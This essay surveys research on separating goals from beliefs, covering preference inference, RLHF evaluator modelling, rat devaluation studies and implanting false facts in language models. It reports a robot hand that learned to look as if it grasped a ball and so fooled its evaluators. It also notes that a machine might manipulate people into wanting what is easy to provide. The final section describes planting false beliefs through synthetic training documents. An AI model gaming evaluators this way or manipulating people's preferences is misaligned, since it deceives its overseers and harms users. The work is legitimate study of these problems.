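Separating someone's beliefs from their values matters most when the beliefs can be only partly corrected. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to make one from a bottle he thinks contains gin. A friend who knows that the bottle contains petrol can take it away without asking how much he wants the drink. A friend who thinks there is a small chance of petrol has to know how much he wants the drink compared with avoiding poison, and can't infer this from his willingness to drink, because he may have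 thought the chance was zero. Railton's fully informed adviser is like the first friend. Doctors and financial advisers are usually like the second, and so is any AI that knows more than the people it serves but can't predict everything.

Such an adviser could stick to supplying evidence, but this would leave some mistakes uncorrected. Suppose the wife's original credence was 10 per cent because she couldn't bear to think about her husband staying ill, although the evidence she had already seen supported 15 per cent. If she starts from 10 per cent when she takes the test result into account, her new credence will be too low as well. To correct the mistake, the adviser has to know that her original credence was too low, and he can't learn that from her choices about insurance. Harsanyi suggests learning about someone's informed preferences from other people who know more about the options.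 The adviser could ask women whose husbands did stay paralysed how much money matters to them now, though their answers would help only if she is like them.

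## Whether goals can be recovered from behaviour when beliefs may be false

An adviser who wants to correct someone's mistakes has to know which of that person's choices were mistakes. AI researchers face the same problem when they want a machine to learn people's goals by watching them. The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high total over time. In the inverse method, the machine is given the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

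Several reward functions will explain the same behaviour even if the person never makes a mistake. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes none of her choices. A more serious ambiguity comes from seeing her in too few places. If she always leaves a building by its only door, we can't tell whether she likes the street outside, but watching her in other buildings would help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a third ambiguity, which arises because people make systematic mistakes. Watching someone in more places may not remove it.

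### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants. Her *planner*, p, is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. Together they produce her *policy*, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer in their argument already knows π completely and can predict everything she will do, so it would learn nothing by watching her for longer. It has to infer p and R from π.

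Any reward function fits π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three simple but absurd explanations, which they call "degenerate". Suppose the woman with the umbrella takes it whenever rain is forecast. The table shows how each explanation accounts for her taking it.

| Planner | Reward for taking the umbrella | Reward for leaving it | How she chooses |
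|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | picks the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | takes it whatever the rewards are |

Under the first explanation, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. If she forgot the umbrella one day and got soaked, she wanted that too. Under the second, everything she does is a mistake. Under the third, she wants nothing, and her behaviour follows a rule, like the card by the front door.

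The sensible explanation is that she wants to stay dry and sometimes misjudges the weather. Her behaviour also fits the opposite goal, because she might want to get wet and be bad at it in exactly the way that makes her look like someone trying to stay dry.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that the degenerate explanations do very well on this measure:

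1. Any planner and reward function that fit π can be used to generate π, by applying one to the other. This takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than π itself.
2. A programmer who has π can build each degenerate explanation with a few more lines. The greedy one, for example, needs only the rule "give 1 for the action that π would choose and 0 for any other".
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation could be.

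If π takes 1,000,000 bits and each of these extra steps takes 100, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and a degenerate one needs only about 1,000,100. The mirror image of the sensible explanation is about as short as the original because it adds only two minus signs.

The argument depends on the programming language in which explanations are written. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages whose basic steps are short. This seems fair, since nobody could design a language that favours the sensible explanation in this way without already knowing that explanation.

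"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also argues, as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is *longer* than the degenerate ones, because it has to include how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how large this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists showed people Allais's gambles, the participants gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If what counts as a mistake depends on who is judging, the behaviour of the person being judged can't determine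 it alone.

This is plausible, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible explanation were as short as the degenerate ones, a preference for simplicity would give no reason to choose it over them.

### What a wrong guess could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the loss from ignorance by *regret*, the difference between the best total reward a machine could have obtained for someone and what it did obtain. They use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

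Comparing a reward function with its opposite shows why. Suppose the best policy earns 10 under one reward function and the worst earns −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. A machine whose policy earns 6 has a regret of 4. If the person's real reward function is the exact opposite, the same policy earns −6 when the best policy would earn 10, so the regret is 16. The two regrets always add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more. The machine can limit its regret to 10 in both cases by choosing a policy that earns 0, but no policy can guarantee less.

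The bound gives no reason to think the worst case is likely. Hardly anyone would take seriously the idea that people want the opposite of what they seem to want. But their reason for dismissing it must come from something other than the person's behaviour, since both reward functions fit that behaviour equally well.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence shows that he has the four tens. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same action. We could learn more about her goal by watching her play when she knows what Bob holds, but only if we assume that she would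 act sensibly on that knowledge.

Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative" for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting fairly rationally. We could not learn these assumptions from behaviour, however much of it we observed. People must share many of them, because we often agree about one another's mistakes.

The ambiguity is more dangerous if the machine can change people's behaviour. If a manipulative advert makes someone buy a product, the purchase fits both the theory that she wants it and the theory that the advert overrode what she wants. A machine that assigns even a small probability to the first theory might calculate that it would gain from making people want things that are easy to provide.

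### How far this applies to practical learning

To explain someone's behaviour, engineers consider a limited family of planners chosen in advance, not every possible program. They often assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out the anti-greedy and indifferent planners, but it is normative and can be wrong. If a woman smokes every day but wishes she could stop, a system that treats mistakes as random will infer that she wants to smoke.

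Favouring explanations that run faster would not rule out every degenerate explanation either. The greedy one has to compute what π would choose before it can assign each reward, but the indifferent planner just runs π, so it takes no longer than π itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated doesn't help, because an explanation could be greedy in some situations and indifferent in others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

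A better objection is that real observers have seen only part of someone's behaviour and have to predict the rest. "She wants to stay dry" makes a useful prediction about what she will do in a hailstorm, and a list of her past actions doesn't. Yet a degenerate explanation can borrow the prediction. It could work out what someone who wanted to stay dry would do, produce that behaviour, and still give her a reward of zero for everything. So a preference for simplicity may lead a machine to predict her very well without leading it to describe her goals correctly. This makes the problem look less hopeless, because a program that predicts her well might contain something like her goals, even if nothing in her behaviour shows which part of the program that is. (Looking inside the agent is another approach.)

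### When the goal is known but the beliefs aren't

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which an observer who knows an AI's goals tries to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. The observer then uses those beliefs to predict what the AI will do in a new setting.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works on ordinary patients. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. There are five equally common kinds of patient.

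| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Does well on treatment 0 | Does well on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no | yes |
| 2 | poor | no | yes |
| 3 | poor | yes | no |
| 4 | good | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no |

Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of ordinary patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the AI uses treatment 1. But the data don't show how patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 would respond if the second drug improved their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs the AI could have, both of which fit everything in the table but make opposite predictions about the new patients.

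| The AI's beliefs | Share who would do well on treatment 0 | Share who would do well on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 20% | 80% |
| Second set | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. An observer who has seen only ordinary patients can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

The observer knows that patients of kinds 1 and 4 already have good blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both kinds and treatment 0 only for kind 4, so treatment 1 leads by 20 percentage points among these patients. The other 60 per cent of patients might all do better on treatment 1, or all do better on treatment 0. The AI must believe that treatment 1 is somewhere between 40 points worse and 80 points better than treatment 0 overall. This range includes zero, so the observer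 can't rule out either choice.

More data of the right kind would help. If 80 per cent of ordinary patients had good blood pressure and responded in the same proportions as kinds 1 and 4, treatment 1 would lead by 40 points among them. The remaining 20 per cent couldn't outweigh that lead, so the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0. Seeing the AI succeed in several environments can also narrow the range.

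These bounds assume that the AI's beliefs about its training environment are correct and that it always chooses what it thinks best. If its beliefs are only approximately correct, the range widens. In one calculation, it runs from 55 points worse to 88 points better. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer has no idea how, the observer can't rule out anything. The range also widens if the AI's own goal only resembles the one its designers intended. With no known connection between the two goals, the observer again learns nothing.

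Some beliefs are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. They prove that no pattern of behaviour can confirm or rule out that the AI believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

Knowing the goal therefore helps, but it isn't enough to determine the AI's beliefs. An observer with the right data can at least rule out some choices. If the observer knows neither the goal nor how the AI pursues it, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies and every goal remains possible.

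### Inferring preferences and mistakes together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gets further by listing in advance the mistakes an agent might make. Its program compares many possible agents who differ in what they like, what they believe, how random their choices are and how impatient they are. It gives more probability to the agents who were more likely to act as observed.

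The impatient agents value a reward *d* days away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its immediate value. If *k* is 1, such an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day comes, she will change her mind and take the $100. "Sophisticated" agents foresee these changes of mind, unlike "naive" agents.

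Suppose Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop near the café and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. The program infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts.

Beth walks to a café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be "sophisticated", meaning she knows that she would give in to temptation if she passed the shop. But her route also passes a closed noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the café. The program keeps both explanations. If Beth knew that the noodle shop was closed, her walk is no evidence about how much she likes noodles.

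In another test, an agent ate doughnuts on two of three trips and went to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. But a system that only counted visits would have favoured the doughnuts.

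Evans and colleagues use people's judgements as the standard for their program. This is a reasonable way to get the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, since people already share many of them, but the program will also copy any mistakes that people commonly make about one another. It can identify preferences only because its list of possible agents is short. If the list included an agent who likes long walks past closed noodle shops, that agent would fit Beth's trip very well.

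### Separating rewards from expectations

Developers can show people pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour and ask which they prefer, instead of watching what people do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the machine learns a reward function from the answers. To interpret the answers, developers need a theory of how people judge the clips, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three such theories.

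In the main example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. The grid might be a row of seven squares, with the treasure on square 7 and the robot on square 2. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to square 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to square 4. Most people would prefer B. But someone who thinks a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right would prefer A, because she thinks square 1 is next to the treasure.

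- *Partial return* adds up the rewards within the clip and ignores what happens afterwards.
- *Cumulative advantage* adds up how far each move falls short of the best available move. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed this measure.
- *Bootstrapped return* adds up the rewards within the clip and then adds the person's own estimate of the rewards still to come.

| Score | A, if she thinks there is a wall | B, if she thinks there is a wall | A, if she thinks the grid wraps | B, if she thinks the grid wraps |
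|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

For example, if she thinks the grid wraps, she expects the robot on square 1 to lose 1 for taking one more step and gain 10. She therefore estimates its future reward as 9, and the bootstrapped return of clip A is −1 + 9 = 8.

Partial return predicts that everyone will prefer A, so it can't explain why most people would choose B. The other two scores both predict that the choice will depend on what the person believes, but a machine would learn different things from that choice under each. Suppose a person wrongly thinks the grid wraps, and the machine knows that there is a wall. If the machine interprets her choices by cumulative advantage, it assumes that she knows about the wall too, so it can explain her preference for A only by supposing that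 she finds something on the left very rewarding. If it uses bootstrapped return, it can record that she *expects* good things to follow from square 1, without changing its estimate of her rewards.

The machine can tell a person's rewards from her estimates of the future because the estimates count only at the end of a clip, while rewards count throughout. If two clips end on the same square, the estimates cancel out, and her choice between the clips depends only on the rewards along the way.

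A machine that mistakes expectations for rewards may pursue a means as if it were an end. Suppose it estimates that standing on square 1 is worth 1.5 per step. After the cost of each step, a robot gains 0.5 every time it stays there, or 4.5 over nine steps. Walking from square 1 to the treasure would earn it only 4, so it never leaves. Marklund and Van Roy give a similar example from chess, in which someone may usually prefer clips where a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because she thinks this helps to win. They also cite experiments from 2017 in which Christiano and colleagues used partial return, and the learned rewards included rewards that people merely expected.

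### The theorem and what it assumes

Marklund and Van Roy prove that bootstrapped return can separate goals from beliefs if two axioms hold:

1. Some reward function represents what the person wants. When she compares possible futures, including uncertain ones, she prefers the one with the higher expected total reward in the long run.
2. The person has some fixed idea of what will happen after a clip ends, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines will follow it. Her idea can be wrong.

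The situation in which the clip ends must also have no effect on how often each situation occurs in the long run of that imagined future. Under these conditions, some reward function and some estimate of the future together reproduce all her choices between clips. In any such pair, the reward function correctly represents her preferences between whole futures, so a machine that finds such a pair can use its reward function with the machine's own, better beliefs.

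The condition about the long run is restrictive because many of the most important choices have permanent consequences. It holds on the grid if she thinks the robot will always reach the treasure eventually, but fails if she thinks one clip will end with a car permanently at the bottom of a cliff.

The axioms also contain the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. The first requires that the person's rewards depend on what the robot does, so she can't be rewarded just for giving whatever answer she gives. The second requires that she choose the clip whose future she prefers, which rules out the anti-greedy and indifferent planners. Her choices could show that no reward function and estimate fit them, but not that she is choosing the clips she likes rather than the ones she dislikes, since someone who hated treasure and always chose the worse clip would give the same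 answers. Few people would object to assuming that someone who is asked for the better clip tries to pick it, but the theorem relies heavily on that assumption.

To test how quickly a machine could learn in this way, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. They compared clips of three steps, and the probability of choosing one clip over another rose with the difference in score:

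P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The machine recovered nearly the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Learning took longer when the simulated people's estimates of the future were larger, and less time when both clips ended on the same square. These results confirm that the method can work, but the simulated people followed the formula exactly, and 15,000 comparisons is a lot for a grid of 25 squares.

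Marklund and Van Roy also asked whether the machine would recover the right goals from unlimited data if it used the wrong theory of how people choose. The table shows the results.

| How the person really chooses | Machine assumes partial return | Machine assumes cumulative advantage | Machine assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
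| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails in the third row. Suppose someone thinks the grid wraps and watches the robot on square 1 bump into the left wall five times. If she judges by bootstrapped return, she scores this −5 + 9 = 4 and a single bump 8, so her answers reveal that wasted steps are penalised. If she judges by cumulative advantage, she counts every bump as a perfect move, because she thinks it should have led to the treasure. Five bumps then score 0, the same as one. The method therefore relies on people judging what they see happen, not just whether the robot did what they would have advised.

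### What evaluators expect and what they think they saw

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's expectations affect their judgements. They asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Some people had first watched the car drive well, some had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some had watched neither video.

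The people who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed attention checks, and it used only the answers they were extremely confident about. The study gives modest support to the idea that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. It is evidence against partial return, but it doesn't show that people use bootstrapped return.

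An evaluator's false beliefs about a machine can also make the machine perform worse. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues used an evaluator's preferences to train a robot to reach a goal near some cliffs when half of its moves were random. The robot scored an average of −7.36 when the simulated evaluator knew how unreliable it was, and −8.45 when the evaluator thought it was fully reliable and so favoured routes close to the cliffs. But when only a tenth of its moves were random, the robot did better with an evaluator who thought none were than with one who knew the true rate. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling evaluators about a machine's limitations before asking for their preferences, which tries to correct the false belief instead of inferring it.

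People can also be wrong about what they have just watched. In an early experiment, developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, and evaluators approved because they thought it was holding the ball. The machine was in effect learning to look as if it were grasping the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating an evaluator's approval as a judgement of what she believes happened. If we know she thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval shows that she values grasping, and the machine can learn to grasp the ball.

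We can describe each clip by its features, such as whether the hand grasps or lifts the ball. An evaluator's rating is the sum of the values she places on the features she believes are present. Suppose she rates a clip at 5 because she thinks the hand grasped and lifted the ball. Grasping and lifting are then worth 5 together, but we don't know how much each is worth. If she gives 2 to a clip in which she thinks the hand only grasped the ball, then lifting must be worth 3. We can now work out the true value to her of any combination of the two, even in clips she misunderstood.

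Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Suppose we know what the evaluator believes about each clip, and combinations of those beliefs can reproduce the features of everything the machine might actually do. Then her ratings determine the value of all those possible behaviours. If either condition fails, some ambiguity remains, as it did when we had only the first rating.

But we can't work out what she believes from the ratings alone. Lang and Forré point out that they always fit a trivial theory in which the only feature is "goodness" and she believes each clip contains as much of it as the rating she gave. That theory is useless because we would need to know what is really good for her before we could apply it. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might supply a good enough substitute for a list of the evaluator's features and beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they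 haven't tested this.

The machine's own beliefs may be wrong too. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a machine that can't fully observe its surroundings and has to estimate them from an imperfect model. They separate the error caused by too few comparisons, which more data would reduce, from the bias caused by the faulty model, which more data wouldn't remove.

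### Training on known beliefs and desires

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of identifying beliefs and desires by using simulated people whose beliefs and desires the researchers already know. The simulated people walk between 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. The researchers trained a neural network to infer what each person wanted and which places that person thought were closed, and then to predict where the person was going. It is a useful clue when someone stops visiting a place she used to like, because she may think it has closed.

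The network keeps separate estimates of beliefs and desires, so the researchers could change one without changing the other. When they replaced a person's desire to attend a class with a desire for food, the predicted destination shifted towards places to eat. When they changed the person's beliefs to mark the destination as closed, the network usually gave it a lower probability.

The network was much worse at detecting false beliefs than its overall accuracy suggests. It classified 76 per cent of beliefs correctly, but most of the beliefs were that a place was open. It scored 33 per cent on a stricter measure, which combines how many of the false beliefs it found with how often it was right when it reported one. When the researchers removed beliefs from the network, its predictions of where people were going changed by less than one percentage point. Training a machine only to predict behaviour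 would therefore have done little to make it learn what these people believed. Doering and colleagues do not claim that beliefs and desires can be identified from behaviour alone, and the simulator that supplied the right answers has no equivalent for real people.

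## Whether brains and trained networks store goals apart from knowledge

Watching an agent may never reveal what it wants, so the usual test is to change how much an outcome is worth to the agent, teach it nothing else, and see whether its behaviour adjusts at once. If a rat separately stores "this lever produces sugar" and "sugar is good", it should press the lever less as soon as it stops liking sugar. If it has stored only "press this lever", it will keep pressing until it learns that pressing no longer produces something it likes.

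### Rats that go off their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran this test on hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by making the rats ill after eating it. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it now produced nothing, so they couldn't learn during the test that pressing led to a food they disliked.

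The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed the lever less than the control group did. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats must have remembered which food the lever produced and combined this with their new dislike.

Later experiments showed that the new dislike doesn't always affect behaviour straight away. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes rats that became ill once after drinking sugar water. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test, as though they had to discover that they no longer liked it. But the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back without tasting the food again.

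Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half the rats became ill straight after the session, and the others six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

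A rat could therefore act as if it no longer wanted sugar when it came to the lever, but still pull the chain that led to sugar. This suggests that rats store what an action leads to separately from how much they want that outcome, but that no single record of how much they want sugar controls everything they do.

### A cue for something disgusting

A change in the body's needs can also change what an outcome is worth. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats that whenever a metal lever appeared, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea would follow. The water went straight into their mouths through a tube, so the rats didn't have to press anything. They found the salt water disgusting and learned to retreat from the lever. They learned to approach and nibble a different lever, which appeared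 before sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

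Nothing in the rats' past could have taught them to like that lever. They must have remembered that it predicted salt, because if they had remembered only that it predicted something nasty, needing salt would have given them no reason to approach it. This is strong evidence that they stored what the lever predicted separately from how good or bad that outcome was.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. Leaving out any later rewards, it is:

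attraction of the lever now = learned value + log κ

The number κ represents the current state of the body and brain. If that state is the same as during training, κ is 1, and the learned value doesn't change because log 1 is 0. If the lever has a learned value of −3 and the need for salt raises κ to 100, its attraction becomes −3 + log 100 ≈ −3 + 4.6 = 1.6. But κ can't apply to every lever, or the one that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. To apply κ to the right lever, the brain needs a record of what each lever predicts.

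Not every action or response to a cue adjusts so quickly. Robinson and Berridge point out that rats with a new need for salt often have to taste it in that state before they will perform an action that used to produce it. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that in 48 rats, the habit of approaching a cue for sugar survived an aversion to the sugar, but the habit of going to the place where the sugar arrived did not. Responses to cues may adjust faster to a basic bodily need than to a learned aversion.

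### Three ways to store value

Theories of learning offer three explanations of how an animal could pass or fail such tests. Suppose a rat can walk from an entrance through a corridor to a chamber with food worth 10. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, so the entrance is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The rat goes in because the alternative, staying in its cage and eating a snack, is worth only 5.

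A *model-based* learner stores which place leads to which and, separately, how rewarding each place is. It works out the 8.1 when it has to choose.

A *model-free* learner stores only the 8.1. After each step, it compares its estimate for the place it has just left with the reward it received plus 0.9 times its estimate for the next place, and corrects part of the difference. Over many walks, the worth of the food raises the estimate for the entrance, but the learner keeps no record of where that number came from. The 8.1 is a product of a belief about what is in the chamber and a desire for food, rather than either one alone.

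The *successor representation* is in between. It stores a table, M, of how often the learner expects to visit each place from each starting point, with later visits counting for less. For the rat, M is:

| Starting from | Visits to entrance | Visits to corridor | Visits to chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chamber | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that the value of a starting point is the sum, over all places, of the expected visits to each place times the reward there. For the entrance, this is (1 × 0) + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 10) = 8.1.

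Now suppose the rat eats the same food in its cage, becomes ill, and values the food at 2. A learner with the successor representation replaces the 10 with a 2 and gets 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so it stays in its cage. A model-free learner still has 8.1 stored for the entrance, so it goes in. *Reward Bases* notes that a learner that has stored M can easily recompute every value after any change in the rewards.

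Suppose instead that the food is still worth 10, but the route has changed. The experimenter puts the rat in the corridor, and it finds that the corridor now leads out of the maze. The learner corrects the corridor's row of M to 0, 1, 0. But it hasn't walked from the entrance since the change, so the entrance's row still predicts 0.81 visits to the chamber. The learner therefore values the entrance at 8.1 and goes in, although it will find no food. A model-based learner combines "the entrance leads to the corridor" with "the corridor leads outside" and correctly values the entrance at 0.

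| Learner | Value of the entrance after the food drops to 2 | Value of the entrance after the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 8.1 (wrong) | 8.1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 1.62 (right) | 8.1 (wrong) |
| Model-based | 1.62 (right) | 0 (right) |

The successor representation stores rewards separately, but M isn't pure knowledge of the maze, because it predicts where the rat's own habits will take it. If the corridor also had a side room that the rat never entered because it was empty, the entrance's row of M would give that room 0 visits. If the rat then started from the corridor one day and found food worth 50 in the side room, the room would still add 0 × 50 = 0 to the value of the entrance. The rat's old goals determined its habits, which determined its predictions, so a learner can store its goals separately and still have knowledge that depends on what it used to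 want.

### How people choose

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, tested which kind of learning people use. Seventeen people chose between two symbols in each of 201 rounds. Each symbol led to its own pair of options 70 per cent of the time, and to the other symbol's pair the rest of the time. The person then chose one option from that pair for a chance to win money. The chances of winning changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

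Suppose a woman chooses symbol A, lands on the pair that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner would become more likely to choose A, because choosing A led to a win. A model-based learner would become more likely to choose B, because B more often leads to the winning pair.

People used both methods. When Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in learning from reward, also reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched people's choices. The researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free values. The two methods may therefore be much less separate in the brain than in theory.

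The 39 per cent could include some use of the successor representation, because this task changes the rewards but never the routes. Neuroscientists later taught 58 people short sequences of pictures that led to money. They then changed either the rewards or the order of the pictures, and showed people only the later part of each sequence. Afterwards, people revised their preferences among the starting pictures in both cases, but more after a change in the rewards. People using only a model-based method would have adjusted equally well to both changes, and people using only the successor representation wouldn't have adjusted to a new order at all. So people seem to use a mixture of these methods too.

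### When wants affect beliefs

In all three designs, the learner believes what it has experienced, whether or not it likes it, but people's likes and dislikes often affect what they believe. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay by the AI company Conjecture, gives the example of someone who rejects evidence because it comes from political opponents. It also describes someone who struggles to judge a colleague's criticism of his idea for a new tool fairly, partly because he likes the idea and it is his own.

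Some people treat such cases as errors in an otherwise tidy system of separate beliefs and values. Conjecture objects that this view needs a new correction for every bias psychologists discover. It proposes that beliefs, values and ways of deciding are tangled by default, and that people have to work to separate them, one topic at a time.

Motivated reasoning is poor evidence about how goals and knowledge are stored, though Conjecture is right that a theory with too many exceptions is suspicious. A shopkeeper who records his debts and his hopes in separate books can still write down a smaller debt because he hopes it is smaller. Motivated reasoning shows that beliefs aren't independent of wants, since wants influence how people form them, but it doesn't show that a single state is both a belief and a want. We also have to be able to tell the shopkeeper's hopes from his record of the debts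 before we can say that the hopes distorted the record.

### Implanting false facts in language models

Language models are not designed with separate stores for facts and goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, so any separation has to develop as the model learns. One way to look for it is to change a model's beliefs and see what else changes.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. In their most successful method, an AI wrote tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the claim was true. They then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the claim in a prompt and with editing particular associations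 inside the model.

They tested how far each belief spread by giving the model tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the cake claim, these included writing the code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another AI argue against the claim for four turns.

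Models trained on the documents usually used the false fact in these tasks and defended it when challenged. Prompted models used it too, but often gave it up under pressure, and the effects of direct editing rarely spread to related tasks. Asking a different model, Qwen3-32B, to think for longer made little difference to what it had learned from documents. Training on documents worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

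Slocum and colleagues also used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. A standard probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

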